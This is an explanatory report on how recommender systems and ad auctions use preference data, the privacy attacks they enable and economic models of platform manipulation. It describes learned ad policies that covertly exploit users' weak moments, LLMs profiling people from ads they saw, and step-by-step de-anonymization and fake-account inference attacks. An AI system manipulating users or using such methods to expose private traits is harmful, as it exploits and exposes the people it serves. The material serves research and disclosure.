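# Privacy, manipulation and misreported preferences in recommender systems and targeted advertising

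## How recommender systems learn preferences and advertising uses them

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will want, out of too many to look through, and shows those items first. Recommender systems order the films on a streaming service, the products in an online shop and the posts in a social media feed. Targeted advertising uses data about a person to choose which advertisements they see. Both depend on preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking them or observing what they do. Large platforms often use the same records for recommendations and advertising.

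Recommender systems use what people reveal about their preferences to compute recommendations for everyone. Jeckmans, Beye and colleagues write in *Privacy in Recommender Systems* that more detail about a user usually makes recommendations more accurate but also increases the threat to that user's privacy. A record detailed enough for choosing a film someone will like may also be detailed enough for choosing the advertisement they are least able to resist. People who suspect this have a reason to hide what they like or lie about it.

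### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is information that people deliberately give about their preferences, such as ratings, likes and answers to questions. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers preferences, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. A viewer who abandons a film after ten minutes gives implicit feedback, probably without meaning to.

Explicit feedback is clear but scarce because most people do not bother to rate things, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes. Implicit feedback accumulates through ordinary use but is harder to interpret, since a click may be accidental and a purchase may be a gift. Inaction is even harder to interpret. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of how researchers prepare such data, notes that a missing interaction does not necessarily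 mean dislike. The data look the same whether someone who never watched a film dislikes that sort of film, never came across it, or avoided it because of what watching it would reveal.

Explicit feedback can also include a user's reasons, which behaviour rarely reveals. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a viewer who repeatedly gives horror films low ratings. A system that has only the ratings might stop recommending horror altogether, but the viewer explains in comments that they dislike jump scares and would welcome psychological horror. These comments improve the recommendations and also give the platform information about what frightens the viewer.

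### A prediction from three users and four films

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's preferences from those of people with similar records. One of the first systems to do it, Tapestry, picked out messages from internet mailing lists for individual readers, according to Jeckmans and colleagues. Current systems are far more elaborate, but an old and simple version shows the principle with arithmetic that anyone can check. Take three invented users who have rated films from one to five stars:

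| | Heist film | Romance | Horror film | Poker drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | not seen |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

To decide whether to recommend the poker drama to Ana, the system first measures how similar her ratings are to each other person's on the three films that all of them have rated. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two people's ratings film by film, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings. If all the ratings are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1.

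- Ana and Ben: (5×4 + 1×2 + 4×5) / (√42 × √45) = 42 / 43.5 = 0.97
- Ana and Chloe: (5×1 + 1×5 + 4×2) / (√42 × √30) = 18 / 35.5 = 0.51

The system then averages the others' ratings of the poker drama, giving more weight to the people most like Ana. Kowald (2024), in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives the general formula, in which the neighbours are the most similar users who have rated the item:

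predicted rating = sum of (similarity × neighbour's rating) / sum of similarities

For Ana this comes to (0.97×5 + 0.51×2) / (0.97 + 0.51), or 3.97 stars. A plain average of Ben's and Chloe's ratings would have been 3.5. The weighting moves the prediction towards Ben's rating, and the film probably goes on Ana's list.

The similarity measure and the number of neighbours both affect the result. Chloe's tastes are the exact reverse of Ana's, but cosine similarity scores the pair at 0.51 because it cannot go below zero when every rating is positive. Pearson correlation, another measure that Kowald mentions, compares each rating with that person's own average and scores Ana and Chloe at −1. A system that used only the nearest neighbour would copy Ben's rating and predict five stars.

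Newer methods mostly replace the explicit search for neighbours. Matrix factorisation, for instance, represents each user and each film by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The prediction for Ana still depends on what people like Ben have reported, so the system has an estimate even though she has told it nothing about poker. Attacks that infer private traits such as gender from preference records rely on the same kind of regularity.

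### How the record enters the advertising auction

Meta trains the main model behind advertising on Facebook and Instagram on people's engagement with both advertisements and ordinary content, using histories of up to thousands of events (Meta, 2025). Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a further step, in which the model weighs a person's past views, clicks and purchases against the particular advertisement it is scoring. The inputs still include collaborative-filtering signals, meaning which users interacted with which items. Meta credits this work and other modelling changes with raising conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

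Alibaba has nearly merged recommendation and advertising. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *UGR*, tested a single model on the recommendation feed of Taobao, the company's shopping site. The model reads a shopper's history and selects one list of products and advertisements from around a thousand candidates at a time. Transaction volume rose by 3.29%. Figures like this show that better predictions increase sales, but they don't measure whether the extra buyers were glad of what they bought.

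When a person opens a page or an app, the platform typically runs an automatic auction for the advertising space, and the highest bid need not win. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) sets out the score that Facebook computes for each competing advertisement:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Ad quality combines users' feedback with predictions from the advertisement's image and text. The advertisement with the highest total value appears. The winner pays only the minimum needed to win, according to *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure advertising effects.

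Suppose a car dealer and an online poker site compete for an ad space on Ana's screen. The dealer bids $4.00 per click and the poker site bids $1.50. Their ads have equal quality scores, so the scores don't affect which ad wins. The platform uses Ana's record to predict a 0.5% chance that she will click the dealer's ad and a 3% chance that she will click the poker site's.

- Car dealer: $4.00 × 0.005 = $0.020
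- Poker site: $1.50 × 0.03 = $0.045

The poker site wins even though its bid is little more than a third of the dealer's. If Ana clicks, the poker site pays about 67 cents, because any bid above $0.020 / 0.03 would have beaten the dealer. Suppose Chloe then opens the same page, the two bids are the same, and the platform predicts a 0.5% chance that she will click on each advertisement. The dealer wins by $0.020 to $0.0075. The two auctions differ only in what the platform has inferred about the viewer.

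The rule for choosing which advertisements to show has changed over time and varies between companies. Facebook's auction originally considered only the bid, according to *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019). Meta's current documentation, *Bidding overview*, says the auction combines the bid with the probability of the desired result. Google's help page for advertisers, *Ad Rank*, explains that a highly relevant advertisement can take a higher position at a lower price than rivals with higher bids. Taobao adds the product of bid and predicted click rate to its ordinary recommendation score. One mobile network, described in *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), in effect holds a weighted lottery in which an advertisement is twice as likely to appear as another if its bid times quality is double the other's.

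The poker site doesn't need to see Ana's ratings, or even choose her, for any of this to work. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) cites estimates that more than 80% of digital advertising now runs through managed campaigns, in which the advertiser sets a budget and a goal and the platform's software decides whom to target and how much to bid. Jeckmans and colleagues list selling preference records to outside firms among the privacy risks, but that is a separate practice, and a platform could stop doing this without changing the auction.

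Platforms have a financial interest in learning more about their users. According to *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt, 2026), most empirical studies find that more detailed targeting information raises ad prices and the seller's revenue. The exception the paper discusses occurs when targeting becomes so narrow that too few advertisers compete for each audience.

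### Manipulation, persuasion and useful matching

Learning people's preferences and using them to target advertising is not manipulation by itself. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides, such as a bias, a compulsion or a passing emotional state.

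Persuasion openly gives someone reasons or incentives to weigh. If the poker site advertises lower fees than its competitors, Ana can compare the fees and decide. Useful matching means using data to show people things they want and would still want on reflection, as when Ana's record leads the platform to advertise a new poker film and she enjoys it. A platform's data might also show that a certain player bets most heavily late at night after a loss. If the player starts seeing offers of free credit at exactly those moments, with no idea why they arrive then, that is manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it.

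A click raises the estimated action rate by the same amount whether the person has found what they were looking for or is at a weak moment. The auction formula has no term for whether the person would endorse the choice later, although the quality score may fall when people complain about an advertisement or hide it.

A platform's use of data can also harm consumers without manipulating them. In the economic model of Bergemann and Bonatti, a platform knows better than its users which products suit them, and its advertisements pair each user with the seller whose products that user values most. The users understand how the platform chooses the advertisements and are right to trust the match. Even so, the platform can steer them away from sellers that do not pay, and it keeps most of the value that its data create. This is an objection to the platform's market power, and it would apply even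 if every advertisement were honest.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some deny that it has to be hidden, since a blatant guilt trip seems manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is going on. Others reply that a person who notices the pressure can take it into account like any other consideration, and so still makes the decision. It is also unclear how much has to be concealed. Most people know that platforms target advertisements, but they rarely know which inference produced the one they are seeing, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as covert. If manipulation also requires someone who intends the concealment, a model that has learned to show gambling offers at one in the morning may not count as manipulative, even though the player loses just as much. From here on, manipulation means covert influence that exploits weaknesses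 in a person's decision-making, so a learned policy can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be.

### Withholding, misreporting and strategic behaviour

Withholding means leaving a preference unstated or avoiding behaviour that would reveal it. For example, Ben loved the poker drama but never rates it because he doesn't want an interest in gambling on file. Kowald notes that some users who worry about privacy do not sign in at all, which leaves the system with no long-term history for them.

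Misreporting means stating a false preference, or acting so that the system infers a false one. Ben misreports if he gives the film one star instead of his honest five. Based on the ratings in the table, the prediction for Ana is 3.97 with Ben's honest rating. It drops to 2 if he withholds his rating, because only Chloe's is left, and to 1.34 if he lies. Ana then gets a worse recommendation even though she hid nothing. The effect is large here because there are only two neighbours, and it may be much smaller in a real system with millions of users.

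Users behave strategically when they choose their actions based on what they expect the system to infer and do next. Their motive need not be privacy. Chloe leaves a nature documentary playing in an empty room because she wants the system to suggest more of them. She is not hiding anything, and the system infers a real preference, but her recorded viewing time includes time when nobody was watching. Conversely, someone who skips ratings out of laziness withholds preferences without acting strategically. A gap in the data is therefore weak evidence of its cause.

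The worry that advertising leads to bad data depends on a chain of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that records of preferences reveal traits that people did not mean to disclose. The second is that knowing those traits lets a platform or an advertiser exploit people, not just match them with things they want. The third is that people fear this exploitation. Such fear is one form of privacy concern, which is worry about how others will collect, use or draw inferences from one's data. The fourth is that the fear changes what people report or do, not just whether they express disapproval in surveys. The fifth is that these changes are large or lopsided enough to damage the data on which recommendations depend.

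Evidence that platforms manipulate people and evidence that people hide their preferences have to be assessed separately, because proof of one would not establish the other. Successful manipulation is covert, so its targets may never learn of it and may keep answering honestly. People who fear exploitation may hide their preferences, making the data less accurate, even if exploitation is rare. The same five claims apply to ChatGPT, which now carries advertising.

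## What can be inferred from a record of preferences

Since the 2000s, researchers have shown several ways to use preference data to learn things that people never chose to reveal. Some methods identify the person behind an anonymous record or recover entries that someone kept private. Others predict traits, such as gender or politics, that are not in the record. Computer scientists call these methods attacks, even when they test them only on volunteers. The attacks' success rates vary widely, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

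### Re-identifying people in the Netflix Prize data

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict its customers' ratings. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, removing the names but leaving the films, ratings and dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could usually identify that subscriber's record.

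The method starts from a few facts about a person's viewing and looks for the record that fits them best:

1. List some films that the person has seen, with rough ratings and dates. A few of these details may be wrong.
2. Give each film a weight of 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it), so that rarely rated films count for more.
3. Score every record in the data. For each listed film, measure how closely the record matches on rating and on date (at most 1 point each), add the two, and multiply by the film's weight. A record's score is the total over all the listed films.
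4. Compare the two highest scores. Accept the top record only if its lead is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise, conclude that the person is not in the data.

Suppose a colleague knows three films that Ben watched. Of the subscribers in the data, 100,000 rated the first film, 1,000 the second and 40 the third. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.087, 0.145 and 0.271. If every detail matches, Ben's record scores 2 × (0.087 + 0.145 + 0.271) = 1.01. A stranger who gave the first two films the same ratings on the same days, but never saw the third, scores 0.46.

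The obscure film matters so much because it rules out almost everyone. Singling out one subscriber among 480,189 means halving the list of candidates about 19 times. Knowing that the person rated a film that half of all subscribers have rated halves the list once, while knowing that they rated a film that only 40 have rated shrinks it by as much as 13 halvings would, and slightly more. Few of those 40 people will also have rated another uncommon film in the same fortnight. Most people have rated some less popular films, and 90% of the subscribers had rated at least five outside the 500 most rated.

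The method could single out 99% of the records from eight films, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two films were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. Without dates, six correct films out of eight identified 84% if the films were outside the top 500. These rates apply to people whose records were in the data, and Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore also deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the method usually correctly found no match.

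They then tried it on a few dozen people who had posted ratings publicly on the Internet Movie Database. For two of them, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate, while the lead for nearly all the others was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but leads that large are very unlikely to be chance. From one of the records, the researchers inferred the man's politics from his ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a Noam Chomsky documentary, and guessed at his religious views from his ratings of two films about Jesus, though these inferences are much less certain than the match itself.

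Netflix said it had also altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared two acquaintances' real histories with the released versions and found changes to 1 of 306 ratings for one person and 5 of 229 for the other. Altering many more ratings would have protected people better but made the data less useful for the contest.

### Recovering purchases from public recommendations

Re-identification requires published records, but in *You Might Also Like*, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues needed only the lists that shops show everyone, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought".

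Suppose an outsider knows from Ben's reviews that he owns five obscure books about card games. One day a book about giving up gambling appears or moves up in the related-items lists of all five. The most likely explanation is that someone who owns all five has just bought it, and that person is probably Ben. This inference fails with bestsellers, because one purchase among thousands barely changes their lists.

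The researchers could make a few confident inferences or many doubtful ones. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, they followed three very active users for four months, starting from 200 known books for each. One setting of the attack produced 58 inferences per user, half of them correct, and another produced six, 90% of them correct. Many of the errors came from public libraries with accounts on the site, because a library's collection can contain every book a private reader owns. The attack did worse on the music service Last.fm, where 557 of the 2,612 inferences about one user were correct. In a simulated shop built from the Netflix data, it recovered 4.5% of active users' transactions at 90% accuracy. On Amazon the researchers had no purchase records to check against, so they could only point to cases in which a customer later reviewed the item they had inferred.

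Even an attack that recovers few purchases can harm someone if one of them is a book about an illness. The team tested the method on Hunch, a website that asked its users personal questions and published statistics about the answers. With simulated users, the attack got 74% of the hidden answers right, while a conventional predictor using the same statistics got 34%. The attack could detect the small change that each real answer made to the published statistics, whereas the predictor had to guess from typical patterns.

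Calandrino and colleagues also describe an attack on systems that base recommendations on a user's nearest neighbours, like the one that recommended the poker drama to Ana. The attacker opens several fake accounts and gives each one the same eight or so films that Ben is known to have rated. The nearest neighbours of each fake account are then the other fakes and Ben. Any other film the system recommends to a fake account must therefore come from Ben's record.

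### Predicting traits from likes and ratings

A platform doesn't need to re-identify its own customers, but it may want to know things they haven't told it. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and profiles. Many had also taken psychological tests. The researchers compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers or fewer, much as matrix factorisation does, and fitted a statistical model to predict each trait from those numbers. They tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

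| Groups the model distinguished | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Black and white Americans | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 |
| People whose parents had separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Here it is 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not mean that the model is right about 88% of men, although the phrase "88% of cases" in the paper's summary could suggest that it does.

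The difference matters most when a trait is rare. In this sample 4.3% of the men counted as gay, so 1,000 such men would include 43 gay men and 957 straight men. Suppose a platform flags every man whose score is above a cut-off that catches 80% of the gay men and wrongly catches 20% of the straight men. An AUC of 0.88 allows about these rates if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The platform flags 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so only 15% of the men it flags are gay. A model that labelled every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time but would not identify any of the gay men.

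An advertiser who wants to reach gay men might find the flagged group useful, since it contains them at more than three times the usual rate. But any particular flagged man is probably not gay, and treating him as gay could harm him. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could put someone's freedom or life at risk.

Avoiding obviously revealing likes offers little protection. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that are each only weakly informative. But the labels came from whom users said they were interested in on their profiles, so the study measured how well likes predict orientation among people who had disclosed it. People who hide their orientation may also choose their likes more carefully, which could make the model less accurate for them.

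For traits measured on a scale, the study reported correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For openness to experience it was 0.43, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.50 between two sittings of the openness questionnaire. The two values are close partly because the questionnaire is itself unreliable. Later work has found similar values. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 for income, based on the likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans.

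Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, inferred users' gender from their film ratings alone, and also tried adding false ratings to disguise it. Their model gives each film a weight according to whether men or women tend to rate it, then adds up the weights for each user. It correctly identified the gender of 80.2% of users. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, repeated the work on the same public data, a million ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users, and reached 76% accuracy, or 81% after rescaling the ratings.

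Since 4,331 of the users were men, always guessing "man" would have been right 72% of the time. Predictions based on the ratings were four to nine percentage points more accurate than that. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of men to women, was 0.85 in the original and 0.81 in the repeat, so the ratings contain a good deal of information about gender.

A recommender could also collect such information on purpose. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) designed a method that chooses which films to ask a user about so that the answers reveal a private trait. A new user would see only an ordinary request to rate some films.

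### Inference by language models

A large language model can infer a writer's traits without the data that Kosinski and colleagues needed from thousands of people whose traits were known. An attacker gives the model some text and asks for the writer's likely age, location or gender, and the model answers from what it has already learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues with the first study of this kind of attack. The survey also cites a finding that models with greater general ability infer personal attributes from images more accurately, so results from older models probably understate what newer ones can do.

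*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that conversations with chatbots routinely contain sensitive details and cites evidence that the leakage accumulates over repeated conversations. In a test on 200 examples, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a model given users' full profiles identified their attributes with 100% accuracy. The full profiles left little to infer, so the more informative result is that a query alone could reveal something about the person who sent it.

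Browsing also reveals personal traits. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes earlier work that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) attempts the harder task of identifying a user's type from the pattern of data packets passing between them and a website. It simulated visitors to ten popular sites using language models playing roles such as a cautious older person with little technical knowledge. Real people are less consistent than characters written to differ from one another, so success with simulated users may not carry over to them.

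The most detailed recent test, *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), used only the advertisements that people saw. 891 Australian volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements in their Facebook feeds, about 435,000 in all. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, drew conclusions from each browsing session, and combined these into a profile of the user. Because the advertising auction relies on predictions about each person, anyone who can see the winning advertisements can infer some of what the platform has learned. Ad blockers and coupon finders already have permission to read the pages where advertisements appear.

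Chen and colleagues compared the model with a rule that always guesses the most common answer in the Australian population. Because the volunteers were not typical Australians, the table adds a stricter comparison, with a rule that always guesses the most common answer among the volunteers.

| Trait | Language model | Commonest answer in Australia | Commonest answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
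| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Education (3 levels) | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment (3 types) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party preference (5 options) | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% |

The paper calls the results for party preference "dramatically better than the baselines", but the gap is large mainly because the national rule predicts the conservative Coalition for everyone, and only 3% of the volunteers supported it. Guessing Labor every time would have scored 37.1%, less than three points below the model. The model did identify some supporters of other parties, which a constant guess cannot do. Its results for age and gender are much stronger. Its age estimates were off by less than one bracket on average, and most brackets cover ten years.

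Six people who tried the same task on 100 single sessions were right about gender 74% of the time and about party 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76% and 25%. The automated method was about 50 times faster than the human annotators and cost less than a two-hundredth as much, so it is now affordable to make such guesses about everyone, when before they were worth making only about important people.

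Models also make guesses from very little information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that the models inferred demographics even for suspended accounts, where only a name and a profile picture remained. Such guesses may amount to stereotyping, but an advertiser could still act on them.

### From a trait to a changed decision

None of these experiments tried to change what anybody did. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that insurance advertisements might stress security to anxious people and possible threats to calmer ones, but they did not test whether this would sell more insurance. It would work only if the two groups respond differently and the predictions are good enough to tell them apart. Suppose an advertiser has one message for extraverts and another for introverts, and divides people at the midpoint of their predicted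 scores. With a correlation of 0.40, the figure for extraversion, about 37% of people would get the wrong message, assuming that both the trait and the predictions follow bell curves. Experiments can find an effect of personality-matched advertising only if it is large enough to show up despite these errors.

A system that predicts people's traits poorly may still manipulate them, because a model that predicts clicks directly from past behaviour can exploit a person's weakness without first identifying the trait behind it.

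## Models of when a platform gains by manipulating its users

Economists have used mathematical models to work out when a platform can use what it knows about its users to profit at their expense. The most direct of these models is in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025). To manipulate a user, the platform in this model needs to know only which products similar people tend to overrate at first, not the user's politics or personality. It can learn this from those people's records, much as it would learn their tastes through collaborative filtering.

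### Products that look better than they are

The platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user can find out which only by using it. A product is glossy while something hides its faults. Once it stops being glossy, a bad product eventually produces "bad news", an experience that proves it is bad. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of glossy mobile games that let new players win early. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions credit cards and subscriptions whose costs come later. A scam advertisement, of the kind Meta's platforms have carried, is glossy until the victim discovers the fraud.

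The model has these variables:

- θ is the product's quality, 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. It never changes.
- μ is the user's estimate of the probability that the product is good.
- α is 1 while the product is glossy and 0 otherwise. Only bad products are glossy, and lost gloss never returns.
- λ is the probability that a bad product starts out glossy.
- γ is the rate at which a bad product without gloss produces bad news. If γ is 1 per month, bad news takes a month on average.
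- ρ is the rate at which gloss fades, so gloss lasts for 1/ρ on average.

The user becomes more confident the longer she uses a product without bad news. Over a short time dt, her estimate rises by

dμ = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λₜ)γ dt

where λₜ is her current estimate of the probability that the product, if it is bad, is still glossy. When λₜ is high she learns slowly, because the lack of bad news may only mean that the gloss is working. If gloss never fades, her estimate after time t is

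μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(λ + (1 − λ)e^(−γt))]

If a user starts out 50% confident that a product is good, and a quarter of bad products are glossy, her confidence climbs towards 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%, as long as she sees no sign that the product is bad. It never passes 80% because she knows that some bad products never show such signs.

The user knows that products can be glossy and updates her beliefs correctly. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform can tell which products are glossy for people like her, so she infers nothing from which products it offers.

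The platform charges the user her own estimate of the product's value, which is the most she will pay. If it knows no more than she does, it does best by offering the product she rates highest until bad news about it arrives, then moving on to the next. Once it can see which products are glossy, it may prefer a different order.

### Two games and three months

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ana can play one of two games each month, a card game or a puzzle game. A good game is worth $10 a month to her and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. A quarter of bad games are glossy, and no good games are. If she plays a bad game that is not glossy, she always learns that it is bad at the end of the first month. The platform knows from its data that the card game is glossy, and therefore bad. It also knows that the puzzle game is not glossy,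 so it raises its estimate of the probability that the puzzle game is good to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75), or four in seven.

Suppose first that gloss lasts longer than three months. If the platform offers the card game, Ana pays $5 for the first month. She notices nothing wrong, so she pays $8 for each of the next two, and the platform earns $21. If it offers the puzzle game and the game is good, it also earns $21. But there is a three in seven chance that Ana discovers after a month that the puzzle game is bad and has to start again on the card game at $5, in which case the platform earns only $18. The puzzle game therefore earns the platform $19.71 on average, so it offers the card game.

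Now suppose that gloss wears off within the first month. Any game that lasts a month must then be good, so Ana will pay the full $10 for it. If the platform starts with the card game, it earns $5 before that game fails. It then moves her to the puzzle game for another $5, and earns $10 in the third month only if that game is good. Starting with the puzzle game instead brings in $25 if it is good and $10 if it is not.

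| | Card game first | Puzzle game first |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss lasts: platform's average revenue | $21.00 | $19.71 |
| Gloss lasts: value to Ana minus what she pays | −$21.00 | −$2.57 |
| Gloss fades: platform's average revenue | $15.71 | $18.57 |
| Gloss fades: value to Ana minus what she pays | −$4.29 | −$1.43 |

The platform has a reason to prefer one game over the other only if it can tell them apart. It then picks the card game when gloss lasts, which is much the worse choice for Ana, and the puzzle game when gloss fades, which is the better choice for her. Ana loses money in every row only because one of these two games is certain to be worthless. If the platform lacked the data, she would break even on average across all the games she might meet, because she would pay their average value.

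When gloss lasts, the platform gains $1.29 by choosing the card game, and Ana loses $18.43. The platform would choose the card game even if she rated the puzzle game slightly higher. If she rated the puzzle game at 55% and the card game at 50%, the platform would earn $21.00 from the card game and $20.73 from the puzzle game. A platform without the data would follow her ranking and choose the puzzle game.

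Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any values of γ and λ and however patient the two sides are, users gain on average from the platform's knowledge if gloss fades fast enough and lose if it fades slowly enough. The platform profits either way. The theorems do not cover speeds in between.

The paper defines manipulation a little differently from this report, because its definition depends on whether the user is harmed. Ana doesn't know why she is seeing the puzzle game either, but Acemoglu and colleagues call that effect "helpfulness".

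### Why more choice can make it worse

Extra products normally help a shopper, who has more chances of finding a good one. They also give the platform more chances of finding a glossy one. Keep the same odds, so that one game in eight is glossy, and suppose that gloss never fades and that Ana has time to work through as many games as she needs. Her chance of ending up with a good game is then:

| Games on offer | Platform cannot see gloss | Platform can see gloss |
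|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 63% |
| 5 | 79% | 51% |
| 10 | 80% | 26% |
| 20 | 80% | 7% |

With 20 games, there is a 93% chance that at least one is glossy, and the platform needs only one. It offers Ana that game, she never receives bad news, and she never tries another. A second game still helps her, so the theorem applies only above a minimum number of products. The theorem also requires the user's first estimates to all be close to 50%. A user with strong, well-founded opinions about the products is harder to steer.

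### The case that data improve matching

The platform in Bergemann and Bonatti's model also seeks to maximize profit and has even more information, yet it pairs each shopper with the seller whose products she values most. The platform could sell its recommendations in many ways, but the paper proves that this efficient matching is the most profitable kind of managed campaign.

In the model, a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make, and a shopper who values each unit of quality at θ gets θ × q from it. The surplus is the difference between the two, and it reaches its maximum of θ²/2 when q equals θ. If Ana values each unit of one seller's quality at 4 and another's at 6, the best product from the first creates a surplus of 8 and the best from the second creates 18. Sellers will not pay the platform for value that a poor match does not create. Gloss would earn nothing here, because the advertisement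 gives Ana enough information to see exactly what the product is worth to her before she buys.

The argument therefore does not depend on the platform's goodwill. If prices are held fixed, more precise data make shoppers better off. A product of a given quality costs no more on the platform than off it, and on average, shoppers do better on the platform than on the sellers' own websites.

The platform's power to steer shoppers away from sellers that do not pay depends on knowing more than the shoppers do about what each seller's products are worth to them. If shoppers already knew this, they would buy the same products at the same prices, but the platform could not charge sellers as much. Even a tiny information advantage lets the platform charge sharply higher fees.

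Shoppers can lose from this indirectly, as the paper's simplest case shows. One seller of games uses both the platform and its own website. Half of its customers are casual players who value a unit of quality at $3, and half are keen players who value it at $4. The website cannot tell them apart, so the seller makes the cheap version worse than it needs to be, to stop keen players from buying it. If s is the share of customers who use the platform, the cheap version's quality is

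3 − 1 / (1 − s)

and each keen player's gain from trade is $1 times that quality. With nobody on the platform, keen players gain $2 each. With half of the customers on it they gain $1, and with two-thirds they gain nothing. The website matters this much because customers on the platform can always leave and buy there, so the seller has to match on the platform whatever bargain the website offers. The larger the platform, the more it pays the seller to spoil that bargain.

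Privacy rules can help these shoppers even though they already get the right product. Under a technical condition on how tastes vary, shoppers keep more of the gains if sellers learn only which seller a group of shoppers likes best, and not how much each shopper would pay. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) shows that a platform can sometimes make shoppers better off by sending some of them to products they like less, because this pushes firms to cut prices.

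### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Bergemann and Bonatti's shoppers understand how the platform chooses advertisements, while Ana in the glossiness model does not know what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, she might treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, in which case the platform could not use its data on gloss. That would protect her from the card game but also stop the platform from steering her away from bad games. A user that suspicious might also start hiding what she likes.

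The models also differ in how fast people learn. Bergemann and Bonatti's shoppers learn a product's value before they pay, whereas Ana may take months. Acemoglu and colleagues' summary of *A model of behavioral manipulation* treats gloss that fades quickly as equivalent to users who quickly correct their mistakes. In that case, both models imply that the platform's data improve the match. Which model fits better probably depends on the product. A buyer discovers within days that a pair of shoes pinches, but may need years to see what a loan or a gambling habit has cost.

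Whether the data describe people's tastes or their errors also matters. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) studies a platform that steers people who misjudge offers, and finds that steering based on good information about those mistakes is typically harmful, sometimes extremely so. Advertising auctions count a click the same whether it reflects a taste or an error.

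Two recent models suggest that telling users more can leave them worse off, although it would seem to move them towards the situation Bergemann and Bonatti model, and Acemoglu and colleagues list transparency among their suggested remedies. In *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), making products easier to check can lead the platform to recommend worse ones, and in some cases consumers lose more from the worse recommendations than they gain directly from easier checking. Once checking is easy enough, the direct gain is larger than the loss. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) finds that openness about how a platform displays products helps consumers who are sceptical of new products, but can hurt those who start out more hopeful.

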